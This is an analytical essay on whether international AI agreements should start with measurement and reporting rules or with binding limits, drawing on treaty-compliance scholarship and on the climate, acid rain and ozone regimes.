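# Should AI Agreements Begin with Shared Measurement and Reporting Rules?

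## The question, the terms and the opposing predictions

Governments that try to control a shared danger by agreement must settle how to measure and report the activity and how much of it to allow. They may agree first on how to count and report, and leave any limit for later. The Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries report their emissions but choose their own targets, leans this way. Governments may instead agree first on a limit and leave each side to check the other as best it can. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972, when they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and relied on their own satellites to watch for cheating. Or governments may agree on both at once, as the United States and Russia did in New START, the nuclear treaty of 2010.

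It is still undecided whether agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) will begin with measurement and reporting rules or with binding limits. Governments that cannot agree to limit AI may still agree on how to test AI models and report computing power, and the dialogue between the United States and China is one place where they might do so. Would such rules lead to binding limits or become a substitute for them? Lawyers and political scientists debated much the same question in the 1990s, using arms, trade and pollution treaties as evidence, and reached opposite predictions.

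### The terms

Diplomatic language tends to blur the differences between measurement, reporting and verification. Suppose that several towns share a road and worry about speeding lorries. A *measurement rule* is an agreed definition of a quantity and an agreed way to determine it. The towns might define speed as the average between two marked posts rather than the peak on the dashboard. A *reporting rule* is a duty or promise to disclose measured quantities in a set form and at set times, such as a log of lorry speeds that each haulage firm sends the towns on the first of the month. *Verification* means checking a report against evidence that the reporter does not control, such as footage from a camera that the towns own. A *binding limit* is a legal ceiling on an activity or a prohibition of it, such as a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour. A firm that accurately reports speeds of 130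 has complied with the reporting rule, but that compliance does not by itself make the road safer.

If the towns agree on the posts and the logs before any limit, they follow a *reporting-first sequence*. The average speed in the first year can then serve as a *baseline*, the measured starting level from which they calculate cuts or ceilings. They may also include a *trigger*, a date or measured value, fixed in advance, at which the reporting duty becomes a limit. For instance, the 80-kilometre ceiling might take effect automatically in any year after the average passes 100.

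In AI, the quantity measured may be what a model can do or what went into making it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Unlike a speed camera reading, its result depends on *elicitation*, the evaluators' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and settings. A half-hearted evaluation can therefore give a capable model a low score. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is counted in chips or in operations, and the unit for training is the floating-point operation, or *FLOP*. Most proposals concern *frontier models*, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

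### The case for reporting first

A cut needs something to cut from. If a treaty calls for 30 percent less sulphur dioxide, somebody must first have established how much each party emitted in the starting year. (The parties know this too, and a government that expects its first report to become its baseline has a reason to report high.)

A common count also lets governments see who is doing what. Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an example in the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). A developer could split the training of one large model among computing firms in several countries, so that no national regulator sees anything big enough to act on. An international reporting regime for developers and compute providers would reveal the split.

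The fullest argument for starting with modest commitments is *On Compliance*, by the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993). It argues that states seldom make a calculated choice to break a treaty. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money and officials to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than an assessment at any one moment can show. Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have proved this, and wrote that no statistical test could settle whether states generally keep their word or keep it only when it suits them. As a working assumption, they took states to be generally willing to comply, because this directs attention to things that negotiators can improve.

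If they are right, measurement and reporting rules address the causes of the problem. An agreed definition reduces the ambiguity, and a yearly report gives a ministry a reason to employ someone who can compile the figures. Chayes and Chayes noted that four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half the member states had fully met their duty to report consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. A treaty that relied on those countries' figures to enforce a ceiling from the first day would have had very little data to work with.

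The usual remedy is to "start with a low obligational ante", as the lawyers put it, and strengthen the obligations as experience grows. In international environmental law, the standard way to do this is through a framework convention. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, describes how such a convention sets objectives, some broad commitments and a general system of governance, while later protocols add the detailed rules. The model case is the ozone regime. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation in research and the exchange of information, and the Montreal Protocol added mandatory cuts in ozone-depleting substances two years later.

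Modest initial obligations also bring in governments that would refuse a ceiling, and those governments may see their own interests differently after they join. Chayes and Chayes saw treaty-making as a process in which states partly discover what they want, because each position has to survive argument among ministries at home and then among governments abroad. They suggested that even a vague agreement, which critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator, may be the start of more serious attention to the problem. Speed is another reason to start with modest obligations. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had championed legally binding arms control during the Cold War decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and practical cooperation on reducing threats would lower nuclear dangers faster.

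### The case against

Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties without much threat of punishment, but they doubted the lesson drawn from this. They told a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier pieces.

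Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties are easy to comply with. To account for this, Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, an agreement that requires only reporting has almost no depth, at least where the parties already collect the data.

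They then showed why depth matters, using a model of two countries that each begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened retaliation must grow too. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the model shows why compliance with an agreement that requires little is weak evidence that countries would comply with one that requires much more.

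Downs and colleagues discuss one case, oil pollution from tankers, that the opposing school had cited in support of its own view. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule and required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Surely part of the reason is that a port inspector can check for a tank, while hardly anyone sees a discharge in mid-ocean. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues thought that easier inspection and the threat of detention worked together, and they did not believe that transparency alone could secure compliance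 where the gains from cheating are large.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in its argument. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts but made no provision for enforcement. The paper responds that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would have gone on building the weapons had ceased to exist. It also allows that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This large concession leaves room for starting with reporting, because if measurement changes what governments believe about a danger, it may change what they are willing to sign.

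Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked at environmental treaties for evidence that shallow agreements grow deeper. In one set of agreements, the correlation between depth and the extent of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. This doesn't show that enforcement made the depth possible, but it fits badly with the view that enforcement hardly matters. Data on twenty-one agreements also gave him reason to doubt that regimes that begin with discussion and shared information reliably move towards stricter commitments.

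Downs also drew on a distinction from game theory that explains why measurement rules come easily. In a coordination game, such as choosing a common procedure for bank transfers or for giving notice of nuclear accidents, no party gains by deviating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party is tempted to cheat while the rest cooperate. Agreeing on a common unit of measurement looks like a coordination game, whereas agreeing on a ceiling for something valuable is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so agreement on a unit is poor evidence that agreement on a ceiling is near. The exception is when everyone expects a limit to be set in that unit later, because the parties then have reason to fight over the unit as hard as they would over the limit.

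Critics go further and argue that an easy agreement can make a hard one less likely. Radoslav Dimitrov, a scholar of environmental politics, said on the Ecopolitics Podcast that governments set up an "empty institution" and, when someone presses them for real policy, point to it as something they have already established. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the treaty that the same governments would otherwise have signed.

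Delay carries its own risk, because the activity continues while the parties refine their forms, and the measure they agreed on may become less informative. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will rapidly and drastically increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. If that happens, a reporting threshold in FLOP that catches every dangerous model in its first year may miss many dangerous models a few years later.

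### When information is itself a danger

The lawyers and their critics disagreed about what transparency can achieve, but neither said much about its disadvantages for the state that provides it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) focus on those disadvantages in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it does not. They ask why states so rarely make a deal when one would spare both sides the expense of an arms race or a war.

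The usual answer is fear of cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting the other side look. The trouble is that inspectors who come to count missiles also learn where the base is weak. Write τ for the probability that monitoring will detect a violation in a given period. A workable deal has to satisfy

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The floor, τ_min, is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement: monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. In their model this holds when

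δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ. Success brings the cheat G more than it would get under punishment. The left-hand side is the expected loss. S is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, and the cheat forfeits it by succeeding, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or by failing and getting caught. The factor δ discounts the future. The floor is the lowest τ that satisfies the inequality, and it rises when cheating is quick or brings a large gain.

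The ceiling, τ_max, is the security requirement. The more the monitoring side sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and above the ceiling it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, no level of monitoring makes a deal possible. If monitoring exposed nothing of military use, the two states in the model could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

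States can avoid the problem when they can monitor each other without permission. Coe and Vaynman distinguish closed deals, which each side checks with its own spies and satellites, from open deals, which need the other side's cooperation. Closed deals suit warships, which are large and don't look like anything civilian, but not cyber weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which states could monitor through espionage. In Coe and Vaynman's reading, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections of Iraq after 1991 because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow it, not because it still had weapons to hide.

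Coe and Vaynman provide a reason to doubt the claim that states give up little by joining a reporting agreement. They count voluntary reports among the ways a state opens itself to monitoring, and they point out that a report may let the reader infer things the sender never meant to disclose. That hardly matters between friendly countries, but starting with reporting may require rivals to make the most sensitive concession before anyone has offered limits in return.

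Harack and colleagues observe that one state can form a rough idea of another's data centres and power supply from outside, but cannot reliably learn which computations run inside them. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious work on special hardware and on methods that check a computation without revealing its contents. A reporting phase might give governments that time, provided they use it to develop the hardware. Trager's proposal would protect customers by reporting only metadata where possible. It also allows for exceptions that national security may require, which would tend to cover the activities a rival most wants to inspect.

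Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of verification matters little until both sides are open to a deal, at least in principle.

### Four questions for each case

Past agreements can show which of these predictions holds, and under what conditions. Four questions bring out the differences between them.

1. Could one side see the quantity without the other's consent? If so, a limit may need no reporting phase at all. If not, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to the reports as well as to any inspections.

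2. Was there a trigger? Chayes and Chayes expected obligations to rise with experience, while Downs found that they do not rise reliably. A trigger takes the matter partly out of the hands of later negotiators, who would otherwise have to win the argument for a limit from the beginning.

3. Who checked the reports? Practice varies a great deal, as Xinyuan Dai has pointed out in work on how treaty regimes obtain information. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty an international body carries out inspections itself. Where nobody does anything of the kind, the parties have reporting without verification.

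4. What happened when a party stopped reporting? Chayes and Chayes found that states generally do poorly at filing reports and that their partners tend to forgive them, treating the lapse as technical because the reports are not central to the bargain. In an agreement that consists only of reporting there is no other bargain, and a party that goes silent has in effect left.

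## The climate regime: from inventories to binding targets and back

Since 1992 governments have combined reporting and limits on greenhouse gases in three different ways. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which they signed that year, required its parties to report their emissions but set only a non-binding aim for reducing them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits for rich countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 nearly every country must report, but each chooses its own target and is not legally bound to meet it. The climate talks up to 1997 seem to be good evidence for starting with reporting and adding binding limits later, but events since then fit that sequence less well.

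### From an aim to a limit

Even the reporting was hard to agree on. According to Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019), in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, developing countries feared that reports would become a burden, so negotiators gave rich and poor countries different duties. Developed countries had to submit an inventory of their emissions every year and an account of their climate policies every four years. Developing countries had no fixed timetable and owed a report only if developed countries paid its full cost. The convention also gave developed countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

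The convention also required the parties to review, at their first conference, whether these commitments were adequate. In Berlin in 1995, they decided that the commitments were inadequate and opened the negotiations that ended in Kyoto. No limit would have taken effect automatically if governments had been satisfied with the existing commitments, but the required review saved advocates of limits the work of getting the subject onto the agenda.

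Kyoto came five years after the convention, while the ozone treaties had gone from cooperation to limits in two. Developed countries accepted individual limits that together would cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. Reporting probably did little to bring this about, since the first national reports had only begun to arrive a few months before the Berlin conference, too late to change many minds. But the early start did give governments a method of counting emissions and some practice in using it, and Kyoto's limits depended on both.

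### How to count a country's emissions

No instrument measures the emissions of a whole country. Officials estimate them source by source, multiplying how much of something people do by how much gas each unit of it gives off:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The activity data might be the tonnes of coal that power stations burn or the number of cows on farms. The emission factor is the gas per tonne of coal or per cow. Since a tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), the officials then multiply each gas by a weight that converts it into tonnes of CO2 equivalent. An imaginary country with only two sources, and with rounded factors, would have this inventory:

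| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Gas | Weight | CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 10 million tonnes of coal | 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne | 24 million tonnes of CO2 | 1 | 24.0 million tonnes |
| Dairy cattle | 1 million cows | 0.1 tonnes of methane per cow | 0.1 million tonnes of methane | 28 | 2.8 million tonnes |
| Total | | | | | 26.8 million tonnes |

The total depends on conventions that countries have to agree on. Under the Paris Agreement, they give methane a weight of 28. In Kyoto's first period the weight was 21, and the same cows' emissions would have counted as 2.1 million tonnes. A government that used the old weight for its starting year and the new one for its latest year would report a rise in emissions even if its herd had not changed.

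For this reason developed countries have to follow common guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Weikmans and colleagues write that under these guidelines a government must explain its assumptions, be as accurate as it can, stay consistent with its earlier inventories, keep its figures comparable with those of other developed countries and leave nothing out. Experts have reviewed each developed country's inventory since 2003.

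Some error still remains. The carbon in coal is easy to determine, but the methane from a cow depends on the animal and its feed, and the carbon that forests absorb or release is even harder to estimate. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion less than the year before. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the figures were too uncertain and provisional for UNEP to conclude whether emissions were rising or falling.

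### Why Kyoto's limits needed inventories

Kyoto turned each country's target into an allowance for five years. Roughly, the allowance was the country's emissions in 1990, times the share it could keep, times five. If the imaginary country emitted 26.8 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a cut of 8 percent, it could emit

5 × 0.92 × 26.8 = 123.3 million tonnes

between 2008 and 2012. Without a figure for 1990 nobody could have calculated that allowance, and without inventories for the five later years, on the same method, nobody could have said whether the country had kept within it.

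A small error in the baseline can greatly weaken the target. Suppose the government overstates its 1990 emissions by 5 percent. Its ceiling is then 0.92 × 1.05, or 96.6 percent, of what it really emitted. The 8 percent cut becomes 3.4 percent, so the country can report every later year accurately and still make less than half the cut it promised. In one dispute over a baseline, the enforcement branch of Kyoto's compliance committee ruled in 2009 against Croatia, which had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions.

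Trading made accurate inventories even more important. Governments could buy and sell allowances, and could earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries, so a government that underreported its emissions could sell allowances it should have kept to cover them. Kyoto therefore required more detailed reports than the convention did, and gave reviewers more power. Weikmans and colleagues emphasize that under Kyoto, but not the convention, a review team could raise a "question of implementation" and, if the country failed to resolve it, send the matter to the compliance committee. A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

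These were real penalties, at least for a country that stayed. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Developing countries had no limits, though their share of the world's emissions was growing quickly. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. Good inventories made it easy to see that Canada was over its limit, but they gave the other parties no way to keep it in the protocol.

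### How governments gave up binding targets

The attempt to replace Kyoto with something broader failed at Copenhagen in 2009. Governments settled for voluntary pledges from rich and poor countries alike, and a year later, at Cancún, they added a duty to report on them every two years. China and India at first opposed closer scrutiny. Weikmans and colleagues report that developing countries accepted it once developed countries had agreed to disclose more about the money they gave poorer countries for climate projects. Each side agreed to disclose more in return for more disclosure from the other, and neither accepted an emissions limit as part of the exchange.

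The Paris negotiators took this further. The European Union wanted binding targets on the Kyoto model, while the United States wanted each country to choose its own targets and would not accept a common base year. New Zealand proposed the compromise, which combined voluntary targets for everyone with strong, compulsory reporting. South Africa objected that transparency could not replace legal force.

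So in this case reporting did take the place of limits, and the negotiators knew it. But a binding treaty that covered all the large emitters probably wasn't available in 2015. The United States would very likely have stayed out, as it had with Kyoto, and perhaps several large developing countries would have too. Critics of weak agreements have to compare them with the agreements that were possible at the time.

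A stronger criticism is that the extra reporting fell mainly on developing countries, which had never had a Kyoto limit. Weikmans and colleagues note that the Paris rules on inventories resemble those that developed countries already followed, but are much stricter than before for developing countries. The new transparency was meant to make up for the loss of binding targets, yet the rich countries that gave up those targets kept broadly the same reporting duties.

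### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

The process begins with a *biennial transparency report*, which a government submits every two years. The report contains or accompanies an inventory, and describes the country's target, policies and projections, and the indicators the government uses to track its progress. Developed countries must also report the support they give to others. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

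Other developing countries can claim "flexibility" if they lack the capacity to meet every reporting requirement. They may report three gases instead of seven, or begin their yearly series in 2020 instead of 1990. Each government decides whether it needs this flexibility. It has to name the constraint and say when it expects to improve, but reviewers are not allowed to question that decision.

Technical experts then compare the report with the reporting guidelines and list what the government should improve, sometimes after visiting the country. This review is weaker than verification because the government itself supplies most of what the experts examine. It is also slow. Weikmans and colleagues cite one estimate of 153 working days to review a single country when the team travels there, and 83 when it doesn't. The experts can confirm whether a country has reached its target, but they are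 not allowed to discuss whether the target was adequate. A government that has done almost nothing will still do well in the review if its report is complete and on time.

Next, other governments ask questions, first in writing and then face to face. According to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026), 37 countries, including China, Brazil and Germany, presented their reports at the June 2026 session in Bonn. They received 148 questions from 25 parties, an average of four each. About half concerned targets and the policies for cutting emissions. Delegates also held 14 rounds of five-minute conversations, which were long enough to learn something but too short for close questioning.

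The last step is a compliance committee, which looks into cases where a government has not submitted a compulsory report or a new target, or has not taken part in the questioning. It may take up serious and persistent flaws in a report only with that government's consent, and it cannot impose penalties or sanctions. A finding that a country missed its target does not bring it before the committee. Under Kyoto, by contrast, the reviewers' questions could lead to a ruling and a loss of trading rights.

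### The record so far

Most governments have reported, many of them late. The first transparency reports were due by the end of 2024. By July 2026, 105 parties had met their compulsory reporting duties and 14 had not, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That is a better record than under the previous system. Weikmans and colleagues found that in June 2019, four and a half years after the deadline, only 46 of 156 developing countries had filed their first report under the Cancún rules, although 76 of the 156 could choose when to report.

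New targets have come in more slowly. The same committee counted 149 parties that had submitted one by July 2026 and 45 that had not. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for COP31, that year's climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, reports that 167 parties had submitted targets and 140 had filed first transparency reports by mid-November. The number of reports is higher than the committee's 105, probably because it includes those from countries that were not required to report. Experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had gone through the questioning.

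In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases over missing targets and reports, and wrote to the governments concerned. By its meeting in March 2026, 75 more targets and 13 more compulsory reports had arrived. Some would no doubt have come anyway, since governments often miss deadlines by a few months. Still, Chayes and Chayes would have expected this sort of result from patient reminders to governments that meant to comply.

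The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, and the committee has been reminding governments of the date. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* shows that nearly forty parties, most of them European, had submitted their inventories by 20 May, but none had filed the rest of the report.

The first hundred or so transparency reports came from countries that produced about 75 percent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), although their data stopped at 2022. Such a system can describe slow changes in a country's economy quite well, but it would be much less useful for a danger that could grow severalfold between reports.

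The largest gap in the Paris system is the United States, whose withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Its reporting was already unreliable. Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta, two scholars of climate transparency, wrote for Climate Strategies about an index of how fully countries had met their reporting duties under the Cancún rules. Among the established developed economies, Finland came first and the United States last, chiefly because it had not submitted its third biennial report, which fell due during the first Trump administration. The United States faced no penalty for this, and the other parties still have none to apply.

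They can still see roughly what is happening. UNEP estimated that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, because of higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power. It could make this estimate without a Paris report from Washington because public statistics cover fuel use and power generation. UNEP's lead author told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add a tenth of a degree to global temperatures by the end of the century (ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, 2026).

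The remaining countries' pledges also fall far short of the agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. UNEP projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if governments keep all their promises and 2.8°C under current policies. It now regards a breach of 1.5°C as unavoidable. In the best scenario UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. Carbon Brief reports that this would require a 45 percent cut in global emissions by 2035, whereas the pledges, if governments carried them out in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent from their 2025 level.

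### Does transparency raise ambition?

The Paris Agreement rests on the hope that governments will promise more once everyone can see what they are doing. Weikmans and colleagues describe how this might happen. Within a government, officials who have to collect the figures may notice how far policy lags behind the promise, or find that a measure is working and could go further. Auditors, opposition politicians and campaigners at home can use the figures in parliament or in court. Campaigners abroad can praise the best performers and shame the worst, and other governments can press a laggard that cares about its reputation.

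Poorer countries might also promise more if reports showed that foreign money was really coming. Of the first national pledges, 87 depended partly on foreign finance and another 16 entirely. Finally, the reports contribute to a *global stocktake* every five years, in which governments add up their collective effort and will almost certainly find it too small.

Nearly all of these routes require figures that outsiders can compare, but Weikmans and colleagues doubted that the system would produce them. They saw four kinds of obstacle: different rules for different countries, varied targets, a lack of capacity and a refusal to make political judgements.

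Countries' targets are hard to compare mainly because they take different forms. Suppose that two countries each emit 100 million tonnes today and each promise "20 percent less" by 2035. One means 20 percent less than today, or 80 million tonnes. The other means 20 percent less than it would otherwise have emitted. If its own government projects 150 million tonnes for 2035, the promise allows 120 million, which is more than the country emits today. Reports on finance have a similar weakness, because a government may count a $50 million loan the same as a $50 million grant, even though the borrower has to repay the loan.

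The special rules for developing countries can discourage ambition. A country that claims flexibility may leave four of the seven gases out of its inventory, but it must report any of them that its target covers. It can therefore avoid some work by setting a narrower target. Many developing countries, including large emitters such as Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Egypt, covered only CO2 in their first pledges. The rules came later, so they did not cause this narrow coverage, but they give such governments a reason to keep it.

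Lack of capacity is a real problem in poor countries, where a handful of people may prepare the whole report, but it doesn't fully explain incomplete reporting. Weikmans and colleagues observed that developed countries completed the section on their support to developing countries worse than any other part of the report, and doubted that a shortage of staff was the only reason. A government faces no penalty for leaving out something it would rather not disclose, and the rules keep reviewers from saying much about its motives.

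All this was a forecast, since in 2019 nobody had yet filed a transparency report under the Paris rules. In *Climate transparency's unmet promises*, Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues (2025) reviewed what the older reporting systems had achieved. They examined the claims that transparency makes governments accountable, builds trust, improves climate policy at home and helps poor countries obtain finance, and concluded that none of these benefits had materialised.

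Their most concrete evidence is on finance. Kenya and the Philippines were among the largest recipients of climate finance although they had submitted very few reports, while the least developed countries had described their needs at length and still received too little. On trust, they pointed out that governments have never agreed on what counts as climate finance, so more detailed accounts have not settled the argument over who has paid. On ambition, they said that countries that report extensively are not consistently more ambitious. India had made the same complaint in one of its own reports, writing that decades of advocacy by developed countries had "produced scant results by their own standards".

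This is a short opinion article, and its evidence supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Gupta and colleagues accept that many things influence a country's ambition, and transparency could have a modest effect that a comparison across countries would miss. It might matter a good deal in a country with strong courts and newspapers and hardly at all elsewhere. But the burden of proof is on those who claim that transparency raises ambition. Governments have been filing climate reports since the 1990s, and the transparency division received the largest share of the UNFCCC secretariat's core budget in 2024, so one would expect supporters of transparency to have better evidence by now.

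Even if researchers found that countries with good reporting were more ambitious, they would still have to work out which came first. Weikmans and Gupta suggested in their article for Climate Strategies that ambition may lead to good reporting, the reverse of the usual account. A government that is proud of its climate policy has good reason to describe it fully, and one that has done little may prefer to report late or not at all. Finland's place at the top of their index and the United States' at the bottom fit this idea, but two countries are weak evidence, and Weikmans and Gupta offered it only as a hypothesis. It also fits poorly with the later article, in which Gupta and colleagues did not find that good reporting and ambition went together. To settle the question, somebody would have to follow the same countries over many years and see whether their targets rose before or after their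 reporting improved.

### The case for inventories at home

Defenders of the system can reply that its critics ask too much of it. At the Bonn session, André Corrêa do Lago, who had presided over the previous year's climate conference, argued on Brazil's behalf that without transparency nobody could credibly assess whether countries were delivering on their commitments. This claim is more modest than the claim that reporting raises ambition, and much easier to accept, because nobody can catch a government breaking a promise to cut emissions if it publishes no inventory.

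Inventories are also useful to the governments that compile them. The imaginary country in the table gets nine-tenths of its emissions from coal. A minister who did not know this might spend years trying to cut emissions from cattle instead. *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC, 2026) summarises what developing countries wrote about preparing their first reports. More than twenty parties described better coordination between ministries and better tracking of their targets, and more than twenty reported better data collection for their inventories. Some had built central databases.

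These accounts warrant a little skepticism because the governments were describing their own progress, and many asked in the same documents for more money to continue it. They also described relying heavily on foreign consultants and on small teams that lose expertise when someone leaves. When a consultant writes the report, the ministry may learn very little from it. Better coordination also does not necessarily lower emissions. But these benefits do not depend on shaming anyone, and a country can gain them whatever other countries do.

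Supporters of the Paris Agreement also point to temperature projections. According to the draft from Antalya, some forecasts before 2015 had put future warming above 4°C, and the figure had since fallen to about 2.6°C if countries carried out their plans in full. It is very hard to say how much of this large improvement is due to reporting, or even to the agreement, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same years. The draft also noted the fall in renewable energy costs.

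Gupta and colleagues would keep reporting, but they want governments to agree first on a definition of climate finance and on the features of a target that make comparison possible, such as a common base year. Without that agreement, they argue, more detailed reports will not make countries' efforts easier to compare. This reverses part of the reporting-first sequence, because governments would have to settle some of the terms of a limit before they could use reports to compare their efforts.

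Kyoto's negotiators settled most of those terms in 1997 because they could not have written binding targets without them. Their successors have found it much harder to settle them for voluntary targets. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the Antalya conference ended in November without the overall pact its hosts had proposed, after the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that governments also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national targets. Under the conference's rules, that item goes automatically onto the next session's agenda.

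## Acid rain and ozone: measurement followed by limits

Governments have twice agreed on a framework for research and data about air pollution and then, within a few years, on binding limits. Six years after the 1979 Geneva convention on cross-border air pollution, a protocol required a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions. The Montreal Protocol followed the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer by two years. Judged by the order of events, these are the best cases for starting with measurement, but it is harder to establish that the measurement caused the limits.

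### Who pollutes whom

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations, factories and vehicles react with water in the air. In the 1960s most governments regarded sulphur dioxide as a local nuisance that taller chimneys would fix. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper in 1967 that Europe's growing sulphur emissions were acidifying rain and lakes far from their source (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*). Odén had the data because researchers had been sampling rain in Sweden since 1947 and across Europe since 1954, at first to find out how much it fertilised crops.

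Sweden took the matter to the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, where other delegates doubted that sulphur could travel so far. The Swedish delegate won them over by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then ran a joint study that combined emission inventories, measurements of air and rain, and a model of how the wind carries pollution. From these they calculated "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's pollution lands on each of the others. For two imaginary countries, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year, the table might look like this:

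| Emitted by | Lands on Upwind | Lands on Downwind | Lands elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Downwind | 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 52 | 40 | 28 | 120 |

Three-quarters of the 40 thousand tonnes of sulphur that land on Downwind come from Upwind. If Downwind stopped all its own emissions, it would receive 10 thousand tonnes less, while a 30 percent cut in Upwind would spare it 9 thousand. Sweden received an even larger share of its acidifying deposition from abroad. The Swedish article *Åtgärder mot utsläpp av luftföroreningar i Europa* puts that share at 80 to 90 percent, with Germany and Britain the largest sources.

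The OECD study appeared in 1977, and that year European governments set up a permanent programme to continue the work, the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP). EMEP collects national emission figures, measures pollution in air and rain, and models how it spreads. Together, these provide a rough check on the figures governments report. If a country greatly understated its emissions, its neighbours would measure more sulphur in their rain than the model predicted.

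The matrices gave countries like Downwind a strong reason to want a treaty, since they could not protect their lakes alone. They gave countries like Upwind no such reason, and a selfish government there could even see in them a reason to refuse, because half the benefit of its expensive cuts would go to other countries.

### Why West Germany changed sides

According to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, negotiations for the Geneva convention began with a Soviet initiative and strong support from Norway. The Nordic countries wanted cuts, but Sprinz and Wahl report in *Reversing Course* that Britain and West Germany resisted any specific reduction, so the parties promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution. Governments began with data because they had tried and failed to agree on a limit, not because they thought data was the best route to one.

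West Germany changed its position about three years later, after Germans became alarmed about their own forests. Soil scientists had linked dying trees to sulphur dioxide, and in November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on it. A government report in 1982 classed 7.7 percent of the forest area as damaged, and by 1984 the figure was 17 percent. The Green Party was also winning elections. In 1983 the government backed the Nordic proposal for a 30 percent cut, which it had previously opposed, and it was already drafting strict rules for large power plants at home. In the table, this corresponds to Upwind starting to worry about the 50 thousand tonnes that fall on its own territory.

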